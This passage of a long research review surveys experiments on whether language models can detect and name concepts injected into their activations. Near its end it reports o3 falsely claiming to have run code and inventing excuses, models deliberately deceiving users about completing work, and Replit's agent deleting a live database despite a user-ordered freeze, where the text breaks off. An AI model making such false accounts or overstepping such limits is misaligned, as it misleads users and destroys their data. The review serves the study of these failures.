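"Apple" isn't on the list, so an exact-match grader would never mark it correct. A lenient grader might accept it for "banana" or "lemon", and if it accepted "apple" for all of the roughly 25 food words on the list, the baseline would rise to about 3%. That figure assumes the model claims a detection every time. At layer 30, Qwen claimed one in 53.9% of trials, so always adding "apple" to those claims would be graded correct in about 1.6% of trials.

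Default guesses that happen to be right therefore can't explain most of the correct names. Qwen's highest rate, 13.9%, is more than 100 times the exact-match baseline, and even Llama's lowest, 0.7%, is nearly six times the baseline. The names must depend somehow on what Lederman and Mahowald injected.

The injection could produce this dependence by pushing the model to say the word. In one of Lindsey's "ocean" trials, Claude denied detecting a thought, then wrote, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had affected the text, but the model had not reported it. If a model has already written "The injected thought is about", the same push can lead it to complete the sentence correctly, as in Lindsey's example of a model that says "love".

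The model can also infer the injected concept from its own answer. After an injection of "amphitheaters" in a late layer, Claude first denied detecting anything, then wrote the word where it didn't fit, said this was odd and reported an injected thought. Lindsey counted such cases as failures because the model could have identified the concept this way.

The more demanding baseline for naming is how often the injection alone would have put the word into the answer. Lindsey accepts that naming is unsurprising once a model has noticed something, and says the noticing is what needs explaining.

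### Priming, stopping early and timing

Lederman and Mahowald ran three further experiments to find out whether detecting and naming depend on the same mechanism.

In the first, they replaced the model's "Ok." with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." The right word was now in the conversation, but nothing identified it as the answer. This priming improved naming more than detection at every layer.

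| Model | Largest gain in detection | Largest gain in naming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 22.7% to 34.1% (layer 75) | 6.1% to 23.8% (layer 35) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.7% to 36.5% (layer 40) | 8.1% to 17.4% (layer 40) |

Priming caused no false alarms, so the odd reply alone did not lead the models to report that something had happened to them. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect an injection internally and work out its content by other means. But the result would also fit a single faint signal that carries some content. Someone who glimpses a shape in the dark may be sure that something is there but unable to say what, and a hint that it could be a cat will help them identify the shape much more than it helps them notice it.

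In the second experiment, they stopped the injection at the end of the question, so that it no longer acted directly on the model while the model wrote its answer. They tested only Qwen, and they counted exact mentions of the word because they considered the grader too permissive. Detection stayed about the same. Mentions of the right concept fell sharply for injections at layers 50 to 90, as one would expect if continued injection had been producing the word.

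At layers 20 to 40, though, which include the layer where Qwen detected injections most often, stopping the injection early did not significantly change how often it mentioned the concept. At these layers, whatever led Qwen to the right word was already in place by the end of the question. That could be information about the concept or just a lingering bias towards the word, and this test can't distinguish the two.

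The third experiment measured how far into an answer the named concept appeared. In Qwen, "apple" and other wrong names came after about 12 words on average. Right names came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35. A grader who read the layer 35 answers word by word usually found the claim of detection first, then any wrong names, then the right ones.

Lederman and Mahowald's explanation is that Qwen answers "apple" by default unless steering has time to change the answer. A name that comes after 43 words is weak evidence of access for another reason too. The model wrote those words under the influence of the injection, and they may already hint at the topic, so it could be inferring the name from them.

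### How often steering alone produces the word

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, measured the more demanding baseline. They showed a plain grey image to models that accept both images and text, and injected one of 150 concepts. In one condition, they told the model that an experimenter might inject thoughts and asked it to name any it noticed. In the other, with the same injection, they asked only for the main object in the image and the first word that came to mind.

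| Model | Claims an injection | Names the exact concept | Names it when asked for the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

(The figures for Qwen3.5-35B cover only 50 concepts. A sixth model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, did not follow the second prompt.)

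Google's Gemma was the only one of the five models that named the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked the other question. It did so about nine times as often, with only three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. This is the clearest sign so far that a correct name can reflect more than the injection making that word more likely. Qwen3-VL-8B claimed an injection most often but rarely named the concept.

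The size of Gemma's advantage depends on the choice of comparison question. Qwen3-235B's probability of saying "apple" fell from 97% to 2% between two word requests that a person would treat as nearly the same. Steering may also have to compete with different default answers in different prompts. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, gave the text version of the test to the same Gemma model. They wrote the start of its answer, which claimed to detect an injected thought and ended with "The thought is about", and let the model continue. It then named the concept in about 58% of trials, although it detected injections in only about 40% when it answered freely.

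In that experiment, the researchers' prepared sentence already said that the model had detected a concept, so the model could name the concept without noticing anything. When they switched off the parts of the network that mattered most for detection, detection in free responses fell to 10%, but naming in the prepared sentence fell only to 46%. Detecting and naming evidently depend on largely separate parts of Gemma. Detection also peaks for injections in the middle layers, while naming improves towards the later ones.

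A model can name an injected concept correctly and still be wrong about where it came from. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also asked Gemma what it saw in the image. It reported seeing the injected concept in a plain grey image in 23% of trials at the standard injection strength and 51% at twice that strength. A report counted as correct only if it named the concept and did not claim to see it. Showing Gemma a real object cut the rate of correct reports from 34.7% to 2.7%. With one rewording of the prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of object pictures even though nothing had been injected. For example, it reported the thought "temptation" when shown an apple.

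### Information in the inner layers

A model's written answers may understate what its network contains. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller model than Lederman and Mahowald's. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply, then removed it before asking the question. The injection could therefore affect the answer only through attention to those earlier tokens. They started the model's reply with "The answer is" and recorded the probability of "yes" as the next word, rather than letting the model write an answer.

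By default, the model denied the injection almost every time. The researchers then added a document to the prompt. It explained how information about earlier internal states can reach later ones, and it quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper.

| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Information about the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.61 bits |
| Document on introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% | 1.05 bits |

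Pearson-Vogel and colleagues followed the answer through the network with the logit lens, which converts an inner layer's activations to word probabilities as if they came from the last layer. The injection had little visible effect on the probability of "yes" until about layer 48 of 64. Under injection, that probability then approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 and dropped sharply in the final two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in both of their models. On trials where the model said no, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

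The last column of the table comes from a separate test. The researchers listed nine concepts in shuffled order, asked for the number of the injected one and read the probabilities of the digits at layer 62. They then calculated how much the choice reveals about the concept:

information = Σ P(i, j) × log₂[P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))]

Here P(i, j) is the probability that concept i was injected and concept j chosen, and the sum covers all 81 pairs. If injections had no influence on the choices, the result would be 0. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Each bit is equivalent to halving the number of candidates, so 0.61 bits is like narrowing nine concepts to about six, and 1.05 bits is like narrowing them to between four and five.

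This is real information about content, which the strictest version of the content-agnostic view would not predict. But it is unevenly spread, and the model has default answers here too. The last column of the next table shows how often each choice would be right, calculated from the published figures for the prompt with the document.

| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen across all trials | Right when chosen |
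|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 26% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 33% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 89% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 73% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 6% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 11% |

The model favoured the answer "programming" whichever concept the researchers had injected, perhaps because it is a coding model, so its identification looked almost perfect on the trials where "programming" was correct. It rarely chose "love", but was nearly always right when it did. Averaged over all nine concepts, the model put about 30% of its probability on the right one. Always guessing the same concept would score 11%, so the score corrected for guessing is about 0.21.

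The document's benefit did not depend on an accurate account of the method, since it worked even better when the researchers falsely told the model that they had altered its weights by fine-tuning. When they asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", adding meaningless Latin filler helped most. A prompt that helps one model may also be useless or misleading for another. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document raised the false alarm rate to 97%.

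Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take their results as evidence that a model can report on an intervention. In their main model, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification, but they found no significant relation between detection and identification in two larger models. Lederman and Mahowald object that the effects of steering can persist in a network without the model recognising them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their experiment doesn't rule this out. The model answers with a number from a shuffled list, so the injection can't simply make it output the word "love". But leftover activations for love could still match the word "love" in the list, which might be enough to favour its number.

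A probe can detect injections even in networks that can't recognise anything. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences while a model processed them, and trained a probe to identify which one. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. Even before training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' evidence is stronger than a probe's success, because they read the model's own developing answer to the question. Still, finding information about a concept in the activations is not enough to show that the model has recognised it.

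The two studies' tasks also differed in difficulty. Lederman and Mahowald's models had to produce a word unaided, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model had to choose from nine options, which requires much less information. It would be useful to test Qwen3-235B with the same nine-way choice, leaving "apple" off the list. The model would then have to use whatever it had retained about the concept or give another default answer.

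## Whether detecting an injection shows that a model monitors itself

A model that says "apple" when a researcher has injected "bread" is wrong about the concept but right that something happened. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an argument by Morris and Plunkett that a pattern for bread has no direct connection to the idea of having been injected, so there is no obvious reason why adding it should make a model say "yes, I notice something".

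There are at least four possible reasons. The injection might push the model towards "yes" whatever the question. It might disturb the output so that the model becomes less sure of every answer, and a firm "no" turns into a hesitant one. The network might respond to anything unusual in its activations, including the effects of an unusual prompt. Or it might represent its own state and report that. These explanations predict different answers to other questions asked under the same injection:

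| Explanation | "Is the Earth flat?" | "Is the Earth round?" | "Was this a trial without an injection?" | Odd prompt, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards "yes" | Towards "yes" | Towards "yes" | Towards "yes" | No false report |
| Disturbed output | Towards "yes" | Towards "no" | Away from the usual answer | Possible false report |
| Sense of oddness | No change | No change | Towards "no" | False report |
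| Representation of its own state | No change | No change | Towards "no" | No false report, if the model also knows the source |

An injection could have several of these effects at once, which is one reason why the experiments are hard to read.

### The same push on other questions

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested the first explanation on Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept while the model read one sentence, then asked it to say YES or NO to whether it had detected a thought there. Instead of counting answers, they compared the scores that the network gave to the two words:

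gap = score of "yes" − score of "no"

If no other answer is possible, the gap fixes the probability of "yes":

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

Without an injection, the gap averaged −3.96, which corresponds to a 2% chance of "yes". When Hahami and colleagues adjusted for this preference for "no", the model's accuracy at detecting the strongest injections at the first layer was 97%.

They then made the same injections but asked questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The gap rose by 3.22, compared with 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. The injections had made the model more likely to say yes to any question, and this accounted for the whole rise on the question about injected thoughts. Even then, the gap on that question only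 rose from −3.96 to −0.77, which gives about a 32% chance of "yes", so a user would usually still have read "NO".

*Introspection or entropy?*, a 2026 post on replications in open models, extends the comparison to 14 models from five families. On average, injections shifted the detection question no more than the factual questions, but the models differed widely. The detection question shifted 4.1 points more than the factual questions in Qwen-1.7B and 3.3 points more in a small Llama, while the factual questions shifted 2.8 points more in both OLMo-7B and Qwen-32B. Because such differences cancel out, the average is a poor guide to any one model. The differences also show that the near-perfect match in Llama 3.1 8B isn't a general rule.

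According to the post, these differences arise because injection weakens whatever preference a model starts with, so the answers that start as the firmest "no" move furthest towards "yes". A test with reversed questions supports this. When the right answer was an obvious "yes", as in "Is the Earth round?", injections moved several models towards "no", which a general push towards "yes" can't explain. Qwen-235B also moved towards "no" when asked whether it was in a control trial, but it moved the same way on the question about the Earth, so the shift need not mean that it detected the injection.

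Not every model fits the pattern. Under injection, Qwen-14B became more inclined to say that it was in a control trial, the opposite of what detecting the injection would produce. Mistral-123B moved towards "no" on that question and towards "yes" on the factual ones, which the disturbed-output explanation does not predict. The pattern is much clearer across individual questions than across models, and the reversed experiment is noisy, according to the post.

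Lindsey had anticipated the problem and injected the same concepts while asking Claude unrelated questions. Claude did not say yes to them more often. The post objects that counting answers can miss a shift in the scores. Suppose an injection raises every gap by 3:

| Gap before | Chance of "yes" before | Chance of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.09% |
| −4.6 | 1% | 17% |
| −2 | 12% | 73% |

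If Claude is very sure that the Earth is not flat, its answers could stay the same even if its scores shifted. The middle row is close to Lindsey's main result. A model with a 1% false alarm rate has more than a one in three chance of no false alarms in 100 trials, and a general push would make it claim detection on 17% of injected trials. This is only a rough comparison, because Claude answered in free text and also had to name the concept. But the control rules out a general push only if Claude was about as unsure of the factual questions as it was of the question about injections.

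### Tests that a readier "yes" cannot pass

A model's tendency to say yes can't raise its score when the question is where an injection occurred. Hahami and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, whose yes-or-no answers had been uninformative. They showed it ten sentences, injected a concept while it processed one of them, and asked which one. At the best setting, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When asked which of two sentences had the stronger injection, it was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, these results are 0.87 and 0.66.

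The model located injections best when they were made in the first few layers, and could no longer locate them from about layer 11 of 32. Hahami and colleagues traced this to late injections leaving too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. When they injected a concept at layer 2, every attention mechanism in layer 3 shifted most strongly towards the disturbed sentence, but the right answer formed only gradually over about the next 15 layers, while the network's activations drifted back towards normal.

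Hahami and colleagues call this partial introspection, but note that it seems to rely on the same general machinery that handles ordinary text. Registering a particular sentence as odd would be enough to produce these results. The results rule out a uniform push towards "yes" as the full explanation, but they don't show that the model represents the disturbance as something that happened to it.

*Introspection or entropy?* also tests whether the "yes" depends on which concept was injected. The experimenter asked models whether they had detected a thought about oceans, after injecting either oceans or a very different concept, such as masquerades. None of the 14 models said yes significantly more readily when the concepts matched. This result doesn't establish the post's conclusion that the models have no internal representation of their own state, because a model that detects injections without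 identifying their content, as Lederman and Mahowald propose, would also fail this test.

### Why the replications disagree

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters could detect injections and tell something about their content, whereas the experiments in *Introspection or entropy?* found neither ability in models of similar size. A member of Pearson-Vogel's team explained in a comment on the post that its experiments keep the injection on until the model has answered, which directly disturbs the activations that produce the "yes" or "no". Pearson-Vogel's team switched the injection off before asking the question, which removes most of that noise. The experiments therefore measure different things, and the yes-or-no controls apply less strongly to a design that ends the injection before the question.

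The disagreement about Llama 3.1 405B is sharper. Lederman and Mahowald found that it could detect injections. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a 2026 post, reports no successes in 400 trials by Lindsey's measure, which requires the model to both detect the injection and correctly name the concept. It also reports no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. The model didn't mention the concept when injections were weak, and repeated it in long strings of nonsense when they were strong.

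The choice of layer probably accounts for much of the difference. The post tested injections at layers 70, 84, 90 and 100 of 126. Lederman and Mahowald had their best results at layer 30 and their worst at layers 70 and 80. The post also tested only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", with 20 trials for each combination of settings. A model with a 10% success rate at one combination would score zero there about one time in eight. Running the model at reduced numerical precision, to fit it on rented hardware, may also have altered its activations.

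The post tentatively concludes that the ability comes from something particular to Anthropic's training. The null result does show that size and ordinary assistant training don't guarantee success on Lindsey's strict measure. But it provides little evidence about the layers where the same model had done well.

### When the prompt alone makes things odd

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel examine a different weakness in Lindsey's experiment. Only the trials with an injection are unusual, so a model that detects only that something is odd would score as well as one that detects injections. To distinguish these two abilities, they added "gaslight" trials, in which they left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

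At first, the models had to choose between reporting an injected thought and reporting no injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B behaved much as Claude had, detecting a fair number of injections and raising few false alarms in ordinary trials. They also mistook many gaslight trials for injections. According to the paper, four open models often make this mistake, but the evidence is clearest for these two, and Qwen2.5-72B hardly ever reported an injection in any condition.

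The mistake is understandable with only two options, because "no injection" may reasonably count as the worse description when the text has just told a model that it is obsessed with oceans. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, manipulation through the text. With three options, Llama performed near chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely matched Claude's pattern with two options, also failed with three.

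This failure is strange because the gaslight trials require no introspection. The sentence about the obsession is in the prompt, so a model could classify every one of those trials correctly just by reading it. The models must have had trouble with the question or the options, and a sense of oddness would not produce Qwen's preference for "nothing happened". The experiment is good evidence that "I detect an injection" does not reliably mean there was one, but weaker evidence about what the models detect instead.

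Singh and colleagues also caution that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. For example, a person may be aware of a tune in their head without realizing that they heard it in a shop.

### Labels that the input gives away

Another line of research had seemed to show that models can read their own activations. In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues gave a model short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with one of two labels. The label depended on where the model's own activations fell along some direction. The model then labeled new descriptions much more accurately than chance.

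Singh and colleagues show that the model could have got these labels right without monitoring its own activations. In one version, the direction came from a probe trained to recognise unethical actions, so the model could get most labels right by judging the ethics of each action. When they retrained the probe on shuffled labels, the new direction still described the activations but no longer matched anything in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label. In another version, the direction was the one along which the activations varied most. A simple classifier given only the input, before the network's first layer had processed it, predicted those labels at least as well as the model did.

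Singh and colleagues found the same problem in work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) on conflicting beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave a model a sentence saying that the capital of France is Rome, although the model had learned that it is Paris. They measured how strongly the model's activations favoured each city, sorted the strengths into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the words "France" and "Rome", without the sentence that creates the conflict.

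| Belief whose strength is predicted | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Known fact, Llama 3 70B | 46% | 50% |
| False claim, Llama 3 70B | 54% | 55% |
| Known fact, Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 57% |
| False claim, Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 50% |

The classifier had an easier task because it learned from several hundred examples, while the model had only 30 in its prompt. The original interpretation still fails, because it required the answer to be unavailable outside the network. A plausible reason for the classifier's success is that models retain facts about famous places more firmly than facts about obscure ones, and a place's name is enough to tell whether it is famous.

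### What second-order computation would require

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is identical with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection passes the test of privileged access, but argue that passing is not enough. Everything a language model does depends on its activations. When it judges that a film review is positive, it uses activations that represent the review's tone, and nobody calls that introspection.

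They therefore require second-order computation, in which the model forms representations about its own task-related representations. "The capital is Paris" would be first-order, and "my answer about the capital was a guess" would be second-order. They compare this to reflection in programming languages, which lets a program look up what kind of data it has stored and use that information. An ordinary program that calculates a bill uses the price of each item, but only a reflective version could also report that it holds a value called "price" and that the value is a whole number. The fact that language models use their activations does not show that they also form representations about them.

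A high score on detecting injections doesn't show that a model monitors itself. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. It would catch many injections, and its reports would depend causally on the injection, but it would understand nothing about the state it was reporting. Distinguishing such a rule from self-monitoring requires evidence about how the network is organised. Singh and colleagues point out that researchers can get this evidence for language models because they can observe every step of the computation, which psychologists can't do with people.

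The demand is strict, and not everybody who studies introspection would accept it. The philosophical accounts that match Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition, for example, involve no inner monitor. Singh and colleagues say they are criticizing only the claim that models have a dedicated capacity for inspecting themselves.

### The circuit in Gemma

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supplies some of the evidence about organisation that Singh and colleagues ask for. Macar and colleagues, whose team includes researchers at Anthropic, worked mainly with Google's open Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts. They first checked whether the model might be reporting injections only as an excuse to talk about the injected concept. The model still detected injections when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept instead, and when the prompt penalised it for naming one. It gave no false alarms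 in either case.

The researchers then tested whether some concept patterns simply push the model towards "yes". If so, reversing a pattern should reverse its effect. They took pairs of easily detected concepts, injected the difference between their patterns, and then injected the same difference with its sign reversed. In 23% of pairs, Gemma reported an injection both times. A simple push towards "yes" can't explain this, because it would work in only one direction. A disturbance that weakens a confident "no" could work in both, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation in *Introspection or entropy?*.

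To find the components involved, they broke the network's computation down into interpretable features, much as Anthropic's researchers had done for addition. Two kinds matter:

- Evidence carriers sit mostly in the layers just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, each sensitive to disturbances in a particular direction. Some respond to the concept itself, such as a geology feature for "granite", and others to things like interjections.
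- Gates sit in later layers and promote the answer "no". They are most active when nothing has happened. An injection activates evidence carriers, these suppress the gates, and without the gates the default denial gives way.

Altering the components has the expected effects. The drop in Gemma's detection rate to 10% came from resetting the top 200 gates to the values they have without an injection. Copying the gates' values from injected trials into ordinary ones made Gemma falsely claim an injection up to 25% of the time. Removing the evidence carriers that act on the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity. Gemma reports an injection because something stops it from saying "no"; the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" turned out not to matter.

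The gates appear only after assistant training. Gemma's base version, which has had only the first stage of training, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a copy from each stage, the ability to detect injections appeared with preference training, which uses pairs of replies to train a model to favour the better one. Before that stage, OLMo reported injections more often in trials without one than in trials with one. Training on the same sort of pairs with the preferences shuffled did not produce the ability.

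The signal passes through a circuit with distinct stages, which makes it less likely that detection is just a side effect of a general shift toward "yes". But many of the circuit's gates are active during or just before negative answers of all kinds. If the same gates also hold back a "yes" to "Is the Earth flat?", the circuit would be the mechanism behind the general shift rather than evidence against it. Recording the gates while injecting concepts into factual questions would show whether the circuit causes the shift.

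Gemma can also detect injections much more often than it normally does. Removing the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests raised detection from 11% to 64%, with false alarms in 7% of ordinary trials. Adding a single learned vector to the network raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts left out of the training, with no false alarms. Macar and colleagues conclude that models have the ability but underreport it, perhaps because training teaches them to deny having thoughts. The learned vector is weaker evidence for this than the refusal result, because it was trained on correct reports of injections. Macar and colleagues also note that Rivera and Africa trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections, so a high score after training may reflect a newly taught skill.

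### Separate parts for whether and where

The second mechanistic study, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026), tested three smaller models with a prompt containing ten labelled words. The researchers injected a concept at one of the words, or at none, and took the model's answer from its scores for the ten labels and "none". This method avoids both an AI grader and a yes-or-no question.

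| Model | Right position, after an injection | Right "none", without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would score 10%. Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time when the labels were digits in shuffled order, a weakness the averages don't show. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in preliminary tests, so the rates would be lower for concepts in general.

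Random patterns of the same size did not work, and neither did putting the concept's name in the text without an injection. The first result counts against Singh and colleagues' hypothetical rule, which responds only to size. It isn't quite conclusive, because the researchers chose concepts that were easy to locate but did not select the random patterns.

The researchers found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers of each model, about 3% to 4% of its attention heads, the units that copy information from one token to another. The gate heads influence whether the model names a position. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none". One or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position the model names. Forcing the router heads to attend to a different word made that word's label the most common answer,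 though less reliably in Gemma.

In one experiment, the researchers started from a run without an injection, then inserted the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another.

| Model | Names the gate heads' position | Names the router heads' position | Names any other given position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3% | 38% | 1% |
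| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 38% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5% | 40% | 2% |

The gate heads enabled the model to answer, and the router heads mostly determined the answer. When the gate heads behaved as they would without an injection, giving the router heads an injected position did not fully restore the answers.

Macar and colleagues found that removing whole attention layers made little difference to detection in Gemma. The two studies probably differ because of their tasks. An injection at one earlier word can affect the answer only if attention carries the information forward. In Lindsey's set-up, which Macar and colleagues follow, the injection also acts on the tokens where the model produces its answer, so attention has to carry little information forward.

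The September study argues that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it, because noticing an internal change meets Lindsey's criteria if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words. The experiments make a good case for all three conditions but don't meet Singh and colleagues' stricter demand. Attention heads normally pick out tokens that stand out, and a disturbed word may simply be one of these. The gate and router heads don't have to represent the disturbance as a change to the model itself. So part of the remaining disagreement is about what "introspection" should cover, and more experiments of this kind won't settle that part.

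### The models that outsiders cannot test

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of this research. Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models, examined how correct detection relates to models' tendency to deny having mental states, and tested how much of the evidence other explanations could account for. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". Factors unrelated to access to internal states can explain much of what looks like introspection, and Shiller thinks they generally undermine the case for it, although definite conclusions are not yet possible.

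This argument is partly about the burden of proof. If training were likely to produce introspection, ambiguous evidence might be enough to accept that models have it, but Shiller doesn't think anyone should assume that training is likely to do so. The OLMo results complicate the point a little, because the ability to tell injected trials from ordinary ones emerged from preference training that had nothing to do with injections. Training can evidently produce a useful sensitivity to internal changes without anyone planning it, though it is disputed whether this amounts to more than sensitivity.

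The most plausible candidates for real introspection are closed models, and only their developers can inject concepts into them. For this reason, Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on Claude. In the comments on the Llama 405B post, its author says that the decisive experiment would be to ask Claude about one concept while injecting another, and that only someone at Anthropic could run it. *Introspection or entropy?* agrees, but cites as some evidence that large open models have about the same false alarm rate as Claude Opus 4.1. This evidence is weak, because a model that never claims to detect anything also has no false alarms.

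Explaining away the reports of open models doesn't prove that Claude's reports have the same explanation. But Shiller thinks it puts the burden on researchers with special access to show that their models are different. They could do some of this without releasing a model. For example, Anthropic could publish the scores for "yes" and "no" behind Lindsey's control questions, which would show whether injection had shifted them all in the same way.

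## What it did earlier in a conversation and why it failed

Outsiders can't inject concepts into a closed model, but they can often find out what a deployed system did. Its earlier replies are still on the screen, and programs that run commands usually log them. The system can therefore answer a question such as "Did you run this code?" without introspection if it can read the record. In three incidents from 2025, the system either couldn't read the record or didn't use it.

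### Code that o3 never ran

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research organisation Transluce in April 2025, describes tests of an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had no tool for running code. When a user asked for a large prime number, o3 gave a number and said it had generated and tested it with a Python program. The number was not prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 still claimed to have run the program. It said it had copied the number incorrectly and had lost the real prime because it had closed the program. In another conversation, it said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer.

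The researchers first noticed such claims in their own chats. They then had an AI agent play the user in many more conversations and used software to sort the transcripts. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models made similar claims, and its GPT models made them less often. Because the agent was trying to provoke false claims, these results are better for comparing models than for estimating how often ordinary users would see such claims.

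Anyone who knew that o3 had no code tool in these conversations could have recognized every one of these claims as false. In the released version of ChatGPT, o3 could run Python, so "I ran this" was often true.

Transluce suggested several causes. Training that rewards only a correct final answer doesn't penalise a false account of how the model reached it. A model that learned to solve problems with a code tool may act as though it still has one when the tool is missing. And when a user asks how the program worked, describing a program fits the question better than denying that there was one.

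Transluce also pointed out that o3 could not see its earlier reasoning. Before its first reply, o3 may have reasoned that it had no way to run code and would have to guess. If the system deleted that reasoning before the user's next message, o3 would see only its claim that it had run a program. Inventing a closed program would then keep the story consistent.

That could explain why o3 defended the claim, but not why it first made it, since its reasoning was still available when it wrote the first reply. Work on o3-mini, a smaller model from the same series, offers more insight into the first reply. Halstead and Westover gave it code and instructed it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written and report the result. They report that on certain difficult requests of this kind, a model's reasoning frequently shows that it is deceiving the user on purpose. They suspect the cause is a training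 method in which OpenAI teaches models to reason about written rules, but they also propose other explanations and experiments to distinguish between them. If they are right about the reasoning, models sometimes claim to have completed work even though their own reasoning shows that they haven't.

### What remains of the earlier reasoning

Whether a model has access to the reasoning behind an earlier action depends on the software around it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5, the visible messages in a multi-step conversation carry over from one step to the next, but the reasoning is discarded. The exception is when a model calls a tool partway through a task. In that case, OpenAI advises developers to send back all the reasoning since the user's last message so that the model can continue where it stopped.

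Another OpenAI guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, explains how a developer can give later responses access to earlier reasoning. But reasoning that the developer sends back may not reach the model, because OpenAI's servers ignore any parts they classify as irrelevant.

Anthropic moved towards keeping more of its models' earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 automatically preserves all of it throughout a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* lists more conditions for the models of December 2026. The developer's program has to return the reasoning with each request, and changing an earlier message can make the reasoning after it unusable. Many models also can't read each other's reasoning, so if a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Opus answers without Fable's reasoning.

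Suppose a user then asks, "Why did you delete that function?" Opus can see the deletion in an earlier turn, but another model decided to make it, for reasons Opus can't read. If Opus answers in the first person, it will be wrong about who acted, and it can only guess why. The user may also not know that the models switched, for instance when one refuses a request and another takes over. The software gives the developer a list of the reasoning it dropped, so the developer can check what the answering model could see.

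A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted most of this reasoning during users' sessions. As Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains, the company wanted to make it faster and cheaper for users to resume sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On March 26, 2026, it introduced a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, but the bug cleared all but the latest block on every later turn. Claude continued to edit files, but "increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen its earlier steps. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

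The post describes Claude's behaviour, not the accuracy of its explanations, so the effect on self-reports is an inference. One could measure it by asking Claude to explain the same edits with and without access to the reasoning behind them. Even complete access wouldn't guarantee an honest answer. When Hao and colleagues planted a reason in models' reasoning and then asked for it, the models often gave a different one.

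### The database that could be restored

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing it on a project with a live database. He had ordered a freeze, under which the agent was to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the database's contents anyway.

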